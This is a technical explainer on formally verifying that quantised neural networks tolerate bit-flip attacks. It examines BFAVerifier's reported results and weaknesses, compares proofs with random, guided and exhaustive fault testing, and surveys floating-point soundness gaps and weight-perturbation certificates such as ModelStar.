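Wurm's theorem also doesn't settle the case of a single uncertain parameter, even if it varies continuously. If the parameter appears on only one connection in a network without ReLUs, each node's value for a given input changes linearly with it, so the construction above no longer works. Wurm thinks this case is probably NP-hard and probably not ∃ℝ-hard, but he has proved neither.

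## Which networks have been proved tolerant, and which have not?

Zhang and colleagues tested BFAVerifier on classifiers of handwritten digits and on the ACAS Xu networks that advise aircraft. The best results were for digit classifiers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. With the image held fixed, no single bit flip in their parameters could change their answer on any image tested. Most properties of the aircraft networks, however, fail after one flip. On the largest digit classifiers, the method couldn't finish within its one-hour limit.

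These figures come from the February 2025 preprint. The version Zhang and colleagues published that April in *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages* may correct some of the slips noted below.

### The tasks

Each task combines one network, one input region and a bit budget n of 1, 2 or 4. The attacker may change only one parameter, and the network satisfies the property for every region before any bits are flipped.

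The digit networks come in 14 designs, each with a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. They have three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons. A "3 × 100" network, for example, has three hidden layers of 100 neurons each. All use ReLU except two variants of the 3 × 100 network, which use sigmoid and tanh. Each network has 180 tasks, one for each combination of 20 images, three radii (0, 2 and 4) and three bit budgets.

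(The preprint's parameter counts for these networks seem slightly too high. For example, it gives the 5 × 100 network 129,900 parameters, but the layers it describes contain 119,910. Every count is too high by the number of weights between two hidden layers. The counts used here follow the described layers.)

The aircraft networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons and about 13,300 parameters, each stored in 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions because DeepPoly could prove few of the properties on the original networks, even without flips. They kept only the 55 network-property pairs that they could prove on the retrained networks, and tested each with three different bit budgets, for a total of 165 tasks. This selection favours networks that are easy to verify, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

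### Decided is not the same as tolerant

Zhang and colleagues count a task as solved if BFAVerifier either proves tolerance or finds a counterexample. The table separates the two outcomes. In all these tasks, every parameter in the network is vulnerable.

| Networks | Tasks | Proved tolerant | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft, 8-bit | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| six small digit networks, 8-bit, r = 0, n = 1 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
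| small digit networks, all other settings | 2,040 | not reported | not reported | 0 |
| 3 × 100 and 5 × 100, ReLU | 720 | 612 | 20 | 88 |
| 3 × 100, sigmoid and tanh | 720 | 658 | not attempted | 62 |
| 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer | 1,440 | 0 | 0 | 1,440 |

BFAVerifier therefore decided 147 of the 165 aircraft tasks, or 89%, but proved tolerance in only 8%.

The wording about the small digit networks is more misleading. According to the preprint, BFAVerifier "successfully verifies the absence of BFAs [bit-flip attacks] for all 2160 tasks". But 69 of the 120 tasks reported in detail ended with a successful attack, so the sentence can only mean that the tool reached an answer every time. Those 120 tasks cover one of 18 combinations of bit-width, radius and bit budget. For the other 17, the preprint doesn't report how many tasks ended in a proof and how many in a refutation.

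### The aircraft networks

Each aircraft property describes a situation and the advice that the network must give in it.

| Situation and required advice | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intruder ahead and approaching: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| intruder ahead and approaching: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| intruder ahead and approaching: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
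| intruder ahead and approaching: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| intruder near, from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| intruder far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 |

The table doesn't separate the three bit budgets, but its totals are enough to work out some of the results. For "weak left", BFAVerifier refuted all 24 tasks, so all eight networks fail even with n = 1. For "weak right", it proved one task and refuted the other 26. The proof must be for n = 1, because a proof for a larger budget would also cover the smaller ones. So one of the nine networks tolerates any single flip but not two flips in the same parameter, and the other eight don't tolerate even one.

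The "strong left" task without an answer is also false, since the solver refuted all 24 tasks for this property when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without binary search. Altogether, 33 of the 34 pairs with an intruder ahead fail after a single flip, as do at least six of the seven with an intruder approaching from the left.

The results show that a property proved for the intact network usually fails somewhere in its region after one well-chosen flip. They don't show how often a damaged network would give bad advice, because a single bad input in the region refutes the property. These regions are large because they describe whole situations, so a flip that changes the advice at one distance and speed may leave it correct almost everywhere else.

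The property for a distant intruder accounts for nearly all the proofs and for 16 of the 18 unanswered tasks. Binary search helped BFAVerifier most on this property, raising the number of proofs from 10 to 13 and cutting the number of unanswered tasks from 22 to 16.

### How a network can be 99.9% safe and fail every task

The small digit networks show why the share of safe parameters is a poor guide to tolerance. This table gives the results for the 8-bit versions with r = 0 and n = 1, on 20 images each.

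| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Parameters proved safe in first stage | Images proved | Images refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,180 | 92.83% | 99.7% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,400 | 92.87% | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 25,720 | 96.38% | 99.9% | 11 | 9 |
| 5 × 30 | 27,580 | 96.95% | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 3 × 50 | 44,860 | 96.38% | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 49,960 | 97.20% | 99.9% | 0 | 20 |

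The 5 × 50 network is the most accurate of the six. The first stage proved 99.9% of the network's parameters safe, but on each of the 20 images BFAVerifier found a single bit flip that changes the network's answer.

This follows from the definition of tolerance, under which one harmful bit refutes the claim. In a network with 49,960 parameters, 0.1% is about 50 parameters, or 400 bits.

The 3 × 50 network is also listed at 99.9% in the table, but it passed on every image. For 19 of them, the first stage left no parameter unproved. The preprint apparently rounds its percentages down, so "99.9%" can mean anything from one unproved parameter to 50. The rounding matters because even one unproved parameter can decide the outcome of the task.

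The percentages are also high because a large share of each network's parameters are safe for a reason that has little to do with tolerance. In the 5 × 50 network, 39,200 of the parameters are weights on pixels, and most pixels in a digit image are black. A black pixel has the value 0, so any flip in its weights is harmless when r = 0.

At this setting, parameters that could not be proved tolerant in the first stage were usually not tolerant. The first stage failed to prove 73 of the 120 tasks, and the solver refuted 69 of those and proved the other four. The solver took less than a second on average.

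### The networks with 100 neurons per layer

The 3 × 100 and 5 × 100 ReLU networks provide the strongest evidence of tolerance. Zhang and colleagues report them together, so each row below covers 40 tasks per bit-width. The entries give the numbers of tasks proved, refuted and unresolved.

| r | n | 4-bit networks | 8-bit networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 0 |
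| 0 | 4 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 / 0 / 0 | 39 / 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 39 / 1 / 0 | 38 / 2 / 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 / 1 / 0 | 37 / 3 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 32 / 0 / 8 | 25 / 1 / 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 / 3 / 15 | 21 / 2 / 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 / 2 / 16 | 19 / 3 / 18 |

The 4-bit result for r = 0 and n = 4 is the most striking because an attacker could overwrite any one of the roughly 100,000 parameters with any 4-bit value, and both networks would still give the same answer on all 20 of their images. The corresponding 8-bit result, with 39 of 40 tasks proved, covers only some of the possible changes to each parameter.

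All 88 tasks without an answer have r = 4. That radius allows each pixel to change by up to 4 of 255 grey levels, which is enough to make many ReLUs uncertain. The first stage left 115 of the 240 tasks at this radius unproved. Within the time limit, the solver proved 16 of them and refuted 11. So parameters at r = 4 often go unproved because the bounds are loose, whereas those left unproved at r = 0 were usually vulnerable.

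When Zhang and colleagues raised the time limit to four hours, the solver settled some of the remaining tasks. It found more proofs and more counterexamples, but the number of proofs grew faster. Many of the tasks still unsolved may therefore involve tolerant networks that are hard to verify.

The answers to some unanswered tasks follow from other rows. For the 4-bit networks at r = 4, BFAVerifier refuted three tasks with n = 2 but only two with n = 4. At least three of the n = 4 tasks must also be false, so the solver ran out of time on at least one false task.

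The preprint's summary of these networks mistakenly lists all 360 tasks for the 3 × 100 network as solved by BFAVerifier. The correct number is 326, since the same row gives 316 proofs, 10 refutations and 34 time-outs. The detailed results confirm this, because they contain 88 time-outs, which equals the 34 for this network plus the 54 for the 5 × 100 network.

For the sigmoid and tanh networks, BFAVerifier used only the first stage, so it could prove tolerance but not refute it. It proved 347 of 360 tasks for sigmoid and 311 for tanh, compared with 302 for the ReLU network of the same size when using the first stage alone. The first stage is therefore useful even without an exact solver. The counts don't show that sigmoid networks are more tolerant, because each count also depends on how tightly straight lines can bound the network's activation function.

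### Larger networks, but only a sample of their parameters

BFAVerifier has also run on networks with about 5 million parameters (6 million by the preprint's count), but only in experiments where the attacker could change a small sample of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 random weights and up to 100 biases from each layer of all 28 digit networks. In the largest, the 5 × 1,024 network, the sample was 1,110 parameters, or about one in 4,500.

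This test was meant to compare BFAVerifier's first stage with the baseline, which checks every attacked network separately. Such a test can't prove the whole network tolerant.

When every parameter was vulnerable, the method couldn't verify the networks with 512 or 1,024 neurons per layer within an hour. One task on the 8-bit 3 × 512 network, with r = 2 and n = 1, took about 14 hours. Zhang and colleagues attribute the long running times to the number of possible attacks and the size of the mixed-integer programme.

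The first stage alone would probably exceed the limit. The 3 × 512 network has about 932,000 parameters, and each needs at least two SymPoly calculations. On the 100-neuron networks at r = 2, the first stage took about 2,030 seconds per task, or roughly 9 milliseconds per calculation. At that speed, it would take almost five hours on the larger network, and each calculation should take longer there because there are more neurons to bound.

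The largest networks with proofs that cover every parameter are therefore the 5 × 100 networks, which have about 120,000 parameters. They are tiny by current standards, and even for them, 54 of 360 tasks ran out of time.

### How much faster the first stage is

On the sampled parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured these total running times:

| Method | 4-bit networks | 8-bit networks |
|---|---|---|
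| baseline | 72.9 GPU hours | 488.2 GPU hours |
| first stage without binary search | 13.6 GPU hours | 14.0 GPU hours |
| first stage with binary search | 14.2 GPU hours | 14.8 GPU hours |

The first stage was about 33 times as fast as the baseline with 8-bit parameters and 5 times as fast with 4-bit parameters. The number of calculations each method needs predicts almost the same ratios. Over the three bit budgets, the baseline checks 8 + 36 + 162 = 206 altered values of each 8-bit parameter. SymPoly calculates two intervals per budget, six in total, so it should be about 34 times as fast. For a 4-bit parameter, the baseline checks 4 + 10 + 15 = 29 values, so SymPoly should be about 5 times as fast.

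The faster method was almost as precise as the baseline. Without binary search, its first stage missed at most 0.59% of the sampled parameters that the baseline could prove tolerant. Adding binary search recovered all of these, to the precision reported, and took less than one extra GPU hour at each bit-width.

It also proved up to 0.11% that the baseline had missed. This is surprising because the interval contains every value the baseline checks, plus others. Zhang and colleagues explain that treating the weight as a range changes the bounds on later neurons, which occasionally helps. One likely reason is that DeepPoly chooses each ReLU's lower bounding line by area rather than by what would help prove the property, so a wider range can sometimes produce a more useful line.

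### The effects of the radius and the bit budget

The sampled experiments also show how the number of unproved parameters changes with r and n. The table gives the average share of parameters left unproved across the 14 networks at each bit-width.

| Bit-width | r | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.45% | 1.87% | 1.93% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.02% | 2.51% | 2.57% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.05% | 4.75% | 4.85% |
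| 8 | 0 | 0.97% | 1.41% | 1.59% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.59% | 2.11% | 2.33% |
| 8 | 4 | 3.78% | 4.49% | 4.78% |

These shares are higher than they would be across a whole network because the sample overrepresents biases. In the 5 × 1,024 network, biases make up 46% of the sample but only 0.1% of the parameters. The table is therefore useful for comparing settings but not for estimating how much of a network is vulnerable.

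Raising n from 1 to 4 adds at most one percentage point, as expected, because one flip already allows about half of the largest possible change. Raising r from 0 to 4 adds between 2.6 and 3.2 points. Part of that increase is real, since a larger region contains more inputs that a flip might spoil, but part comes from looser bounds.

### Are larger networks more tolerant?

Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks seem more robust to bit flips. With 8 bits, r = 0 and n = 1, the two smallest networks failed on every image, while the 3 × 100 and 5 × 100 networks passed on all of them. A plausible reason is that each neuron in a wider layer adds up more terms, so one altered weight should usually matter less.

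The 5 × 50 network is a major exception. It failed on all 20 images, while the 5 × 30 network passed on all 20, even though the 5 × 50 network has nearly twice as many parameters. Depth and bit-width can't explain the difference because they are the same in both networks. With only one trained network per design, chance in training could explain this exception and some of the successes.

The small and large networks may also differ in how they were quantised. According to the preprint's captions, the small ones come from quantisation-aware training, which accounts for the rounding of weights, and the large ones were quantised after training. But the main text describes all of them as quantised after training. If the captions are right, the comparison mixes the effects of size and training method.

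Among the 100-neuron networks, the deeper one has fewer proofs, 296 against 316, but the same number of refutations. Its other 20 cases timed out, so the difference shows only that the deeper network is harder to verify.

Overall, the results suggest that very narrow networks are fragile. They don't support a rule that adding parameters makes a network more tolerant.

### Are 4-bit networks more tolerant than 8-bit ones?

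Zhang and colleagues also conclude that networks with a lower bit-width tend to be more robust, which they note agrees with earlier work. For the 100-neuron networks, they report 314 proofs and 7 refutations for the 4-bit versions, compared with 298 and 13 for the 8-bit versions.

The difference in refutations is weaker evidence than it looks because the tasks overlap. An image that fails with r = 2 and n = 1 also fails with every larger radius and budget, so one vulnerable image can produce several refutations. The 13 refutations for the 8-bit networks could all come from three images, and so could the 7 for the 4-bit networks.

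The sampled experiments don't support the claim that 4-bit networks are less vulnerable. In all nine combinations of r and n, the 4-bit networks have a larger share of unproved parameters. This doesn't show that they are more vulnerable, because an unproved parameter may still be safe.

The sizes of the possible changes don't favour 4-bit networks either. Relative to the largest original parameter in the layer, a sign-bit flip changes a 4-bit parameter slightly more than an 8-bit one, and the gap widens as more flips are allowed. Four flips can change a 4-bit parameter by up to 2.14 times that largest parameter, and an 8-bit one by up to 1.89 times. A convincing test would compare several trained networks at each bit-width on the same images, with enough time to settle the tasks at r = 4.

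## How does a proof differ from attacking the network and seeing whether it survives?

Most studies of bit flips flip some bits, run the altered network on test inputs and record what happens, without trying to prove anything. This method works on networks far too large for BFAVerifier, but it can rarely show that a network is tolerant.

One successful attack refutes tolerance, because the definition allows no exceptions. A failed attack rules out only one attack vector, and only on the inputs tested. Failed attacks prove tolerance only if the tester has tried every attack vector within the budgets on every input in the region.

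In Szász and colleagues' terms, a program that searches for an attack and returns "true" when it finds none is complete but not sound, because the search may miss an attack.

### What the different kinds of test measure

Random fault injection usually reports the network's average accuracy under randomly chosen faults. In the weight experiments of *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers drew 500 random sets of faults and tested the network with each set on 1,000 images, so the 500,000 classifications covered only 500 altered networks.

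An average can hide large differences between faults. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set randomly chosen weights of a small digit classifier to zero. With 40% of the weights at zero, one version of the network had an average accuracy of 70% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. They conclude that the damage depends heavily on which weights fail, not just on how many. (The runs also started from different random initialisations, so some of the spread may come from training. Without faults, however, the standard deviation was only 0.16 points.)

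A guided search uses knowledge of the network to choose flips that are likely to do damage. It is much better than random testing at finding rare harmful flips, but it gives only an upper limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. If a search ruins a network with ten flips, a better search might need only three. If a search fails, the network may be tolerant or the search may have missed the harmful flips.

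An exhaustive test tries every flip. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) measured accuracy after every single-bit flip in three small 8-bit networks. The networks recognise spoken keywords, detect unusual machine noises and detect people in images. Together they occupy about 650 kilobytes, so the test covered roughly 5.2 million flips.

Nearly all the flips made little difference, so an average over all of them would have made both the keyword network and the noise detector look safe. But in a few short stretches of memory, which hold parameters stored at higher precision, a single flip could make a network less accurate than random guessing. These parameters take up 4.1% of the keyword network's memory and 2.4% of the noise detector's.

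Even this test measured accuracy rather than tolerance. A flip can change a network's answer on one image without noticeably lowering its accuracy on a test set, especially if it corrects a mistake on another image. In the BFAVerifier experiments, the 5 × 50 digit network failed on all 20 images, but a different flip may have caused each failure. Any single flip might therefore leave that network's accuracy almost unchanged.

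The table shows what each method establishes when the tester checks the network's answers rather than its average accuracy.

| Method | If it finds a harmful flip | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| random fault injection | tolerance refuted | a limit on how common harmful flips are |
| guided search | tolerance refuted | no guarantee |
| exhaustive test on chosen inputs | tolerance refuted | tolerance proved for those inputs |
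| sound verifier | tolerance refuted, once a run confirms it | tolerance proved for the whole region, or "unknown" |

### How easily random tests miss a harmful flip

The 5 × 50 network has 49,960 parameters of 8 bits each, so there are 399,680 possible single flips. Suppose exactly one of them is harmful on a given image. If a tester tries 10,000 different flips at random, the chance of finding the harmful one is

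$$\frac{10{,}000}{399{,}680} \approx 2.5\%$$

With the preprint's slightly higher count of 52,460 parameters, there are 419,680 flips and the chance is 2.4%. For a 95% chance, the tester would have to try 95% of all the flips.

Passing a random test does support a statistical claim. Let p be the share of flips that are harmful. If the tester draws N flips independently, the probability that all of them turn out harmless is

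$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}$$

If each random trial independently makes the network fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once pN exceeds about 3. So if N trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N.

For N = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, or about 120 of the 399,680 possible flips. A network with 120 harmful flips could therefore pass the test, and an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one of them.

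The same limit is useful for accidental faults. If a cosmic ray flips one bit at random, the chance that it changes the answer on this image is probably below 0.03%. A Rowhammer attacker falls between a random fault and an attacker who can flip any bit, because the weak cells in the memory restrict the choice of bits.

More trials lower the limit, but only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flip in 399,680 is harmful, the tester would need about 1.2 million independent trials. There are only 399,680 possible flips, so trying each one once would take a third as many trials and leave no uncertainty.

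The actual 5 × 50 network could easily have passed a random test. BFAVerifier's first stage left at most about 50 of its parameters, or about 400 possible bit flips, unproved per image on average. Testing 1,000 different random flips on an image would have had a 0.25% chance of finding a harmful one if only one of those 400 were harmful, and about a 63% chance if all of them were.

### Better sampling gives better averages

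Researchers have developed more efficient ways to sample faults. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a single bit flip in a 32-bit floating-point network causes a failure. The user chooses a confidence level and a margin of error, and the method calculates how many faults to inject.

It first considers each layer and bit position separately, and groups the stored values according to how much the flip would change them. Each group k gets a risk score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, based only on the size of that change. If $W_k$ is the share of values in the group, the number of injections $n_k$ is proportional to

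$$W_k \sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$$

The square root is largest when the risk score is 0.5, because outcomes in such a group are hardest to predict. If one group contains 90% of the values and has a risk score of 0.0001, while another contains 10% and has a score of 0.5, the first group gets only about 15% of the injections.

This is an efficient way to estimate an average. Bires and colleagues report that it needs up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier method. They also tested a small image classifier exhaustively, flipping bits in the values passed between layers for 5,000 inputs, and found that their estimates were more accurate than the earlier method's.

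But the savings come from testing less where failures seem unlikely, and a proof of tolerance has to cover those cases too. For example, a small change to a parameter usually does no harm, but it can change the network's answer when the top two classes are almost tied.

Sampling works best when failures are common. Abumandour could not test every bit in his larger floating-point networks, so he sampled 100,000 parameters from each. In ResNet-50, 31% of the sampled parameters had at least one bit that cut accuracy by 10% or more when flipped. A sample of that size can estimate such a share to within about 0.3 percentage points, but it would almost certainly miss a single harmful parameter among 25 million.

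### When a test is itself a proof

A tester can try every combination of input and attack if there are few of each. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2019) does this for a network that performs one step of AES, a standard encryption method. For a fixed byte of the secret key, this step replaces one byte with another, so the network has only 256 possible inputs.

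The network has 8 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 256 outputs, which makes 34,176 parameters. Alam and colleagues replaced one parameter at a time with every wrong value it could take, and ran each altered network on all 256 possible inputs. In the terms used here, m = 1, n equals the full bit-width, and the region contains every possible input.

The network gave a wrong output in 6,978 of 264,011,776 cases (0.0026%), so it is not tolerant. But none of the errors came from the 256 output biases, so the test proves that no change to any one of those biases can alter any answer. This proof doesn't depend on how a computer rounds fractions, because the inputs are bits and the stored parameters are integers.

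Alam and colleagues then trained a second network with a penalty on large parameters. Only 0.0000121% of its outputs were wrong, and all the errors came from weights in the second layer. They describe this figure as the chance of a faulty output, which is correct only if the faults are random. They note that a single fault can be enough to break AES, so even this network would need protection for its remaining harmful weights.

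For an image classifier, exhaustive testing is practical when r = 0. Trying all 399,680 single flips in the 5 × 50 network on one image takes about 20 billion multiplications, even if the tester recalculates the whole network for each flip. An ordinary laptop can probably do this in seconds or minutes. BFAVerifier's first stage took an average of 352 seconds per image for the same task.

When r = 0, a well-written exhaustive test could probably also match the guarantee behind BFAVerifier's strongest results for the 100-neuron networks, perhaps in less time. With 8-bit parameters and n = 4, the 5 × 100 network has about 19.4 million possible attacks. Testing them all on one image takes about 2.3 trillion multiplications, which is a modest amount of work for a graphics card. BFAVerifier's first stage took about 754 seconds per image at this setting, averaged over the two 100-neuron networks.

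Flips in some parameters can be tested without running the network with the flip. If the correct class leads another class by a margin d on a given input, and a flip adds c to the other class's output bias, the flip is harmless with respect to that class when c is less than d. If the flip instead adds c to a weight that multiplies a neuron's output h, it is harmless when ch is less than d. In the four-bit network on the input (1, 1), the sign-bit flip in the last weight is harmful because it adds 8/7 with h = 1, and the margin is only 1/7.

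### What a verifier adds when the input can vary

When the radius r is above 0, testing every case is no longer practical. The attacks are still few enough to list, but even a radius of one grey level allows far more images than anyone could run through the network. Zhang and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to enumerate and verify all attack vectors for an input region.

A tester could search for a bad image as well as a bad flip, but a failed search would not prove that no bad combination exists. SymPoly's bounds cover every image in the region.

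The extra coverage can reveal failures that testing misses. On one image, an 8-bit network with 100 neurons per layer tolerated any single bit flip at r = 0 but not at r = 2. The network would correctly pass an exhaustive test on that image alone, but one flip can make it give the wrong answer on a slightly different image.

### False alarms and time-outs

A verifier can fail to prove that a network tolerates a bit flip even when it does, a kind of false alarm that testing doesn't produce. These false alarms were rare on the small digit networks at r = 0 but common on the 100-neuron networks at r = 4. Failure to prove a parameter safe is therefore strong evidence of a real vulnerability in the first case but only weak evidence in the second.

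A false alarm slows the verifier but doesn't make it unsound. If the solver runs out of time, the parameters that the first stage proved safe remain safe, but the network as a whole has no guarantee.

A counterexample can also be less serious than it appears. The exact stage treats each pixel as a real number, so it may report an image with a grey level of 87.3. Such an image violates the property as written, but an ordinary camera can't produce it. Rounding the pixels to whole grey levels and running the attacked network again would show whether the rounded image causes the same error. Proofs don't have this problem, because a proof for all real values also covers all whole ones.

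### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A more fundamental doubt concerns the gap between the exact arithmetic that a proof usually assumes and the rounded arithmetic of a device. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, there is no number between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24}+2$. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ therefore gives $2^{24}$ again, and the order of a sum can change its result:

$$(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

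A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so they always contain the exact value, but not necessarily the value a device computes. If the verifier adds the numbers in the second order, no step needs rounding and it correctly finds that the exact sum is 1, but a device that adds them in the first order still outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues used this gap to test eight verifiers in ten configurations. They gave a digit classifier a hidden component that reacts to the precision or order of the device's calculations. The network worked normally in some computing environments, with 98.11% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% in others. In one case, processing 10 images at once on a graphics card instead of 1 was enough to switch its behaviour.

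They ran the verifiers on 100 test images. All ten verifier configurations missed the hidden behaviour in the network that reacts to precision. They also built three networks that react to the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. None of the eight environments they tried triggered the hardest network's bad behaviour, so the missed detections show a gap in the guarantee rather than an observed failure on a device.

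The verifiers in this test included DeepPoly but not GPUPoly or BFAVerifier. BFAVerifier's first stage uses GPUPoly's soundness option, which is a sensible precaution against rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations but doesn't by itself guarantee that the bounds cover a device that uses a different precision or adds numbers in a different order.

When a device adds 784 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total rounding error is at most about 0.00005 times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. In an ordinary network, these errors accumulate across layers but should matter only when two classes are almost tied. A verifier could allow for them by accepting a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds an estimate of the rounding error.

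The networks built by Szász and colleagues avoid this limit by combining very large and very small numbers in a single neuron, which requires a ratio of millions between them. BFAVerifier's quantisation scheme makes this harder because it uses 8 bits and one step size per layer, so the largest weight or bias in a layer can be at most 127 times the smallest nonzero one. Someone designing a network to deceive a verifier might still build up a ratio of millions over several layers, so the danger is greatest for networks from an untrusted source.

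Testing has an advantage here because a run on the actual device includes the device's rounding. But the results may differ if the operator later changes the software, the hardware or the number of images processed together.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs on the device instead of an ideal network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software-checking tools cope poorly with large networks, so users fall back on testing or on models with unlimited precision. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) instead addresses floating-point behaviour using limits on how fast a network's output can change with its input. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. The networks that BFAVerifier checks calculate in floating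 point, so they don't get this benefit.

### How much depends on the solver

BFAVerifier's second stage relies on Gurobi, a solver that works with rounded numbers and accepts small violations of its constraints. For example, if the solver accepts 0.99999 for a switch η that should be 1, a constraint containing M(1 − η) with M = 1,000 is loosened by 0.01. The solver could then report that a class wins when it is actually 0.01 behind.

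Running the attacked network on the reported input exposes this kind of mistake. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If numerical errors lead the solver to discard a real counterexample, it reports no solution, and BFAVerifier declares the network tolerant without producing an input to check.

Szász and colleagues also showed this risk in practice by testing verifiers on a network that Zombori and others designed in 2021 to exploit numerical errors inside verifiers. Three verifiers that use optimisation solvers missed the network's hidden behaviour, and a fourth stopped with an error from the Gurobi solver. DeepPoly detected the behaviour.

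Zhang and colleagues' detailed results contain 1,335 proofs that cover every parameter, and only 27 of them needed the solver. The other 1,308 depend only on SymPoly's bounds and GPUPoly's handling of rounding.

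## What other guarantees exist for networks whose parameters change?

BFAVerifier's proofs cover a large change to one parameter. Another line of research covers small changes to every weight in a layer at once, such as those caused by rounding or by analogue hardware that stores weights imprecisely.

For these claims to hold, the network must still choose the same class when each weight w takes any value between w − ε and w + ε, independently of the others. The input is usually a single fixed example, as when r = 0. A method's certified ε is the largest half-width ε for which it can prove the claim.

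### Two early certificates

*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts linear bounds from ordinary verification to changes in the weights. If only one layer changes, its inputs are known numbers, so its weighted sums are linear in the changed weights. In later layers, the method encloses each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two parallel lines. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's score and an upper bound on every other score. The method then searches for the largest weight change ε at which these bounds guarantee that the correct class still scores highest.

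When two layers change, the method bounds each neuron separately from the second changed layer onwards, which ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Weng and colleagues wanted the certificates partly for quantisation. If rounding moves no weight by more than the certified ε, it can't change the network's answer on the input the certificate covers.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derived a formula that needs no search. If layer N of an L-layer network changes, and N is not the last layer, the margin between classes i and j shrinks by at most

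$$\varepsilon \cdot \|z\|_1 \cdot R_{N+1} \cdots R_{L-1} \cdot \|w_i - w_j\|_1$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the inputs to the changed layer, and $R_k$ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron of layer $k$. The last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. If several layers change, the bound adds one such term for each, with $z$ adjusted for the changes in earlier layers.

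The formula is quick to compute but can be very loose. Suppose the four hidden-layer weights of the four-bit network may change, and the input is (1, 1). The inputs add up to 2, and the differences between the output weights also add up to 2, so the margin may shrink by up to 4ε. The original margin is 0.143, which gives a certified ε of about 0.036.

The true limit on ε is 0.5. The first hidden neuron's sum starts at −1 and can rise by at most 2ε, so it stays negative when ε is below 0.5. The second neuron's sum stays positive over the same range. The linear bounds of Weng and colleagues use the signs of these sums and certify every ε below 0.5. The formula does not use the signs and counts every change as if it reached the output.

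Its simplicity makes it useful in training, and Tsai and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty. They measured the benefit by attacking the trained networks, so their accuracy figures are test results rather than proofs.

### How ModelStar follows many weight changes

Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, represent the possible outputs of a layer as a star set:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}$$

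The centre c is the layer's output without any changes. Each $\alpha_j$ is an unknown amount of change, and the vector $v_j$ gives its effect on every neuron in the layer. The inequalities $C\alpha \le d$ limit the unknowns, for example to values between −ε and ε.

To build the set, ModelStar writes the changed weights as $W + \sum_j \alpha_j M_j$, where the matrix $M_j$ marks the weights that $\alpha_j$ affects. For a fixed input x, the layer then computes

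$$Wx + b + \sum_j \alpha_j M_j x$$

Each $M_j x$ is a known vector, so the output is linear in the unknowns. The star set therefore contains exactly the outputs that the changed layer can produce. For the input (1, 1), the two sums in the hidden layer of the four-bit network are −1 + α₁ + α₂ and 1 + α₃ + α₄.

A large layer would need too many unknowns if each weight had its own. The first layer of one digit classifier in the tests has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 neurons. Each weight feeds only one neuron, so ModelStar can combine all the changes that affect a neuron into one unknown. The layer then needs only 1,024 unknowns, and the set remains exact. In the small example, α₁ + α₂ becomes a single number between −2ε and 2ε.

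A convolutional filter weight affects many neurons. ModelStar can represent this exactly by using the same unknown everywhere the weight appears, whereas SymPoly bounds each appearance separately. But if a layer has far more weights than neurons, ModelStar has to combine unknowns here too. It then treats the neurons as independent, so its set of outputs becomes a box that includes impossible ones.

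Later layers transform the star set. A weighted sum with fixed weights only changes the set's centre and vectors, so it adds no error. ModelStar computes a ReLU exactly if the sign of every input to it is certain. Otherwise, it encloses the result in a larger star set. The star set is therefore exact for the changed layer's output before its ReLU, but usually approximate for the network's final output.

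A linear programme for each wrong class checks whether the final set contains an output in which that class scores at least as high as the correct one. If no wrong class can, the network is safe for every allowed change. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

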